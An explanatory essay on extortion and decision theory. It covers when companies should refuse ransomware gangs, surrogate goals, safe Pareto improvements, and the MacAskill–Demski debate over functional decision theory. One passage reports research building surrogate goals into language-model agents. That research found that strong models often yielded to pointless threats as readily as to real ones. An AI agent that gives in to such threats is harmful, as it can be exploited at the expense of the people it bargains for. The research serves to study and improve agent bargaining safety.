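Because refusing can't deter a gang that threatens everyone, a company could pay such gangs and refuse the others. If it could tell the two kinds apart perfectly, this would be the best policy in the table, even when 40% of gangs can't predict.

The policy gives capable gangs a reason to pretend to be incompetent. A gang that the company would refuse can earn 10 by sending a clumsy message that looks like one of thousands. If the company detects the pretence with probability d, pretending earns the gang 10(1 − d) − 2d on average, which is positive until d reaches five sixths.

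The company can also make the opposite mistake, refusing a gang that really can't predict and losing 30. If 40% of gangs can't predict, and the company catches enough pretenders to discourage the rest, it can wrongly refuse up to 45% of the gangs that can't predict before always paying would be cheaper.

The company can still go wrong by judging a gang on how intelligent it seems. A program that sends the same demand to everyone predicts nothing, but its owner may decide each month, based on its takings, whether to keep running it. One company's refusal will hardly affect that decision, although widespread refusal would. A falling rock, by contrast, has no owner who profits when people step aside, so stepping aside doesn't make more rocks fall.

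### Clearer policies and cheaper attacks

A company can make its policy easier to predict by keeping it simple and public. "We never pay" requires the gang to understand one sentence and find out whether it is true. "We pay one threat in 15" also requires the gang to estimate a small probability, and "we refuse gangs that can predict us" requires the gang to know how the company will classify it.

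Delegation can make the company's commitment to refuse believable. If the company gives the decision to an agent that has to refuse, the gang can ignore the directors' temperaments. But the gang has to know that the agent makes the decision, that its instructions say to refuse, and that the directors can't overrule it. If the gang knows only that an agent exists, it will keep trying to predict what the directors will do.

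Reducing the damage from an attack helps the company even if the gang doesn't understand it. If better backups cut D from 30 to 15, the company's accuracy threshold falls from 75% to 60%. Backups also help when the gang misreads the company and attacks anyway, in which case a commitment to refuse only adds to the loss.

### Giving the gang something harmless to threaten

The target can also reduce the damage by changing what the gang threatens to do. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann published the first post about it in 2017.

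In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who fears death threats and makes herself care even more about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist would then threaten to make the sphere. She might still hand over her money, but if she refused, the extortionist would make a harmless sphere instead of killing her. People can't easily change their goals like this, but they might be able to build an AI agent with such a goal.

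Suppose the company's software agent refuses half of all demands, and the gang knows this. A threat to attack earns the gang 4 on average and costs the company 20. Now suppose the agent responds to a threat to burn 2 of the gang's own money exactly as it does to a threat to attack. The gang can still earn 4 by making the new threat, but the company loses only 5, because a refusal no longer leads to an attack.

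For a company that always refuses, the same change reduces the cost of misreadings. If a share s of the gangs that threaten it choose the harmless threat, its accuracy threshold becomes

q ≥ (1 − s)D / ((1 − s)D + L).

With s at one half, the threshold is 60%, and with s at 80% it is 37.5%.

Gangs will cooperate only if they don't expect to lose by cooperating, and a gang may suspect that the company refuses more often because refusing has become harmless. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two conditions that might reassure it. Under participation independence, an agent bargains just as hard as it would if the other side had rejected the arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it bargains just as hard as it would if it had known in advance that the other side would reject the arrangement. Researchers haven't settled which condition is necessary. A company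 that faces 90% accurate gangs would refuse even without a surrogate goal, so it could meet foreknowledge independence, the stricter condition. A company that faces 65% accurate gangs could not, because it refuses only when half of them will burn money instead of attacking.

The gang must also believe that the agent really has the surrogate goal. If it thinks the goal is a ruse, it will threaten an attack as before, and Baumann notes that the target is then no worse off than without the goal. DiGiovanni suggests compensating a doubtful threatener by letting it make a cheaper threat. Suppose the gang believes with probability t that the goal is real, and otherwise expects the agent to ignore threats against it. If carrying out the harmless threat costs the gang c, making it earns

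5t − c(1 − t/2)

on average, compared with 4 for threatening an attack. At 95% belief, c has to fall from 2 to 1.43. At 90%, it has to fall to 0.91. Below 80%, the gang prefers to threaten an attack even if the harmless threat is free.

Uncertainty can make the problem worse even if the gang's estimate is right on average. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals under uncertainty*, models a threatener that estimates how vulnerable each goal is to threats. In one example, a threat against a goal of vulnerability x is worth 1 − 1/x, so threatening a nearly invulnerable target is disastrous, while extra vulnerability beyond a certain point adds little. The threatener's estimates follow a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The threatener chooses the surrogate goal (s) over the initial one (i) if

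μₛ − σₛ²/2 > μᵢ − σᵢ²/2.

If the threatener knows the initial goal's vulnerability exactly, the surrogate's median vulnerability has to be 1.13 times the initial goal's when σₛ is 0.5, 1.65 times when σₛ is 1, and 7.4 times when σₛ is 2. The target would have to make itself much easier to extort to redirect the threats. Baumann isn't sure that real threateners have payoffs like these, and with some other payoffs the penalty for uncertainty is smaller or absent.

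Researchers have built surrogate goals into language models but have not yet tested whether threateners respond to them. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the money that spreading them would cost. The researchers wanted a model to give in to both threats equally often.

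Simply instructing a model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Training GPT-3.5 on examples produced the closest match, and a three-step method was nearly as close. The model first decides whether the scenario contains a money-burning threat. If it does, the model rewrites the scenario with an ordinary threat, then answers that version in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals. The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn without any threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models.

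The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. Oesterheld and colleagues also found in preliminary tests that even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones, so the researchers had to tell the models not to. If an agent paid a gang not to burn money, the gang would therefore need to check that the agent had a surrogate goal and wasn't merely confused.

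### Agreeing to avoid the damage

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave nobody worse off, no matter how they would otherwise have bargained. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses as its main example two countries that want the same desert, each of which lets a commission decide whether to claim it. If both send armies to claim it, each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

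The countries can instead tell their commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash of unarmed claims as if it were worth −3. Each commission then has the same incentives as before, so it should make the same choices, but a clash is really worth 1 to each country. If each commission claims the desert a quarter of the time, as in the symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1.

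This requires much more understanding than a simple refusal does. Each side has to see the other's instructions, and each instruction has to apply only if the other side gives a matching one. Otherwise a country could send its army against an unarmed opponent. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study programs that bargain as usual but, if they are about to clash, switch to an outcome that is better for both. They prove that players who are certain that others won't punish them for renegotiating will prefer such programs. But they assume that each program can read the other's code exactly, so their result doesn't cover a threatener with only a rough model.

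Later work offers more ways to reach an agreement. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players promise to pay each other, destroy some of their own gains, or sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result. These options make improvements possible in many more games, but the players still have to commit jointly. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that the parties can verify afterwards. A company can't easily make such an agreement with an anonymous gang. A surrogate goal is more practical because the company can adopt it alone, and the gang only has to choose the harmless threat.

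### When a refuser faces a threat anyway

Even with these measures, a gang may threaten a company that has committed to refusing, and paying would then save the company 20. Whether it should still refuse is one of the main disputes about functional decision theory.

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues against refusing in such situations with an example called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn them to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the person's choice and put the bomb in Left only if it predicted Right. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and it left a note saying it predicted Right. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends Left, because a person whose procedure selects Left would almost certainly have found no bomb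 there.

This breaks a principle that MacAskill calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who knows what situation they are in and what each option will bring should choose the option with the best result. Here that is Right. MacAskill adds that a similar principle would cover near certainty, so it doesn't help to reply that nobody is ever completely sure. The chooser is also the last person in the universe, so they have no reason to protect a reputation.

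Abram Demski replies that the theory should judge a choice by the probabilities that applied before the prediction. On that view, taking Left is a bet that wins at odds of a trillion trillion to one, and someone who complains about it in the one losing case is like a gambler who complains about a good bet after losing it. MacAskill doubts that earlier probabilities are the right standard, since people should generally use what they have learned. For example, someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches but now prefers hummus should choose hummus. Demski answers that a good policy can include the rule "choose whichever you like", so it allows for learning where learning helps.

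Ransomware has the same structure. An extortionist encrypts a company's data only if it predicts that the company would pay after seeing a ransom note. Paying corresponds to taking Right, and refusing corresponds to taking Left with the bomb inside. The extortionist loses money on refusals, so it has a reason to spare companies it expects to refuse, whereas MacAskill's predictor has no stated motive. If a company that would refuse finds a note, the extortionist has predicted wrongly. Defenders of refusing accept the company's loss because the policy usually prevents attacks, while critics say the company is choosing the worse of two known outcomes.

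The company can't avoid the dispute by resolving to pay only when a gang has misread it. A gang that acts on its prediction threatens a refuser only by mistake, so a company that paid after every mistake would pay whenever it was threatened. An accurate gang would recognise this as a policy of yielding.

There is an exception if the prediction concerns a different situation from the one the target faces. As a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out, the predictor may have simulated the person seeing no bomb in Left. The person can then take Left when there is no bomb and Right when there is one, without affecting the prediction. Similarly, if a gang predicts only from how a company answers general questions about ransom, the company could sound determined to refuse and still pay a real demand. This won't work if the gang predicts what the company will do after receiving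 the demand.

### When errors are common

In Bomb, the predictor is so accurate that a person who always takes Left is extremely unlikely to die. Suppose instead that the predictor errs with probability e and that the person values avoiding death at $10 million. Always taking Right costs $100, while always taking Left costs e × $10 million on average. Left is the better policy only if the predictor errs less than once in 100,000 cases. At an error rate of 1%, Left costs $100,000 on average, so defenders and critics should both recommend Right.

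Extortion reaches the same point at a much higher error rate, 25% with the standing payoffs. Above that rate, refusing is a bad policy, so a target can't justify its losses from refusing as part of a good one. At 10%, that justification works, but if 100 gangs consider attacking a company that refuses to pay and act on their predictions, about ten will attack. The company should plan for these attacks with backups or insurance.

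The size of the stakes matters in the same way. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a victim who could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and thinks the victim should obviously pay. If ruin means losing $10,000, refusing is the better policy only when the blackmailer predicts with more than 99.99% accuracy. Few real blackmailers could predict that well, so a defender of refusal can usually agree with Schwarz that the victim should pay.

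Frequent errors also change what a company can infer from a threat. Suppose 20% of gangs threaten everyone and the rest are 90% accurate. A company that refuses to pay receives threats from all of the first group and a tenth of the second, so 71% of its threats come from gangs that its policy could never have deterred. Refusing is still cheaper than paying at that share, because it prevents so many threats from the other gangs. The company should compare the two policies before any threat arrives, and then depart from refusing only if a threat contains evidence that a capable gang couldn't easily fake.

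When refusing is the better policy but the company is still free to pay, there is disagreement about whether refusing is rational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* describes that debate as at an impasse. MacAskill would say that it is rational to be a company that refuses but irrational to refuse this demand, while Demski would judge the refusal by the policy behind it. If the company has already handed the decision to an agent that must refuse, it has no choice left for them to disagree about, but it will still lose 30.
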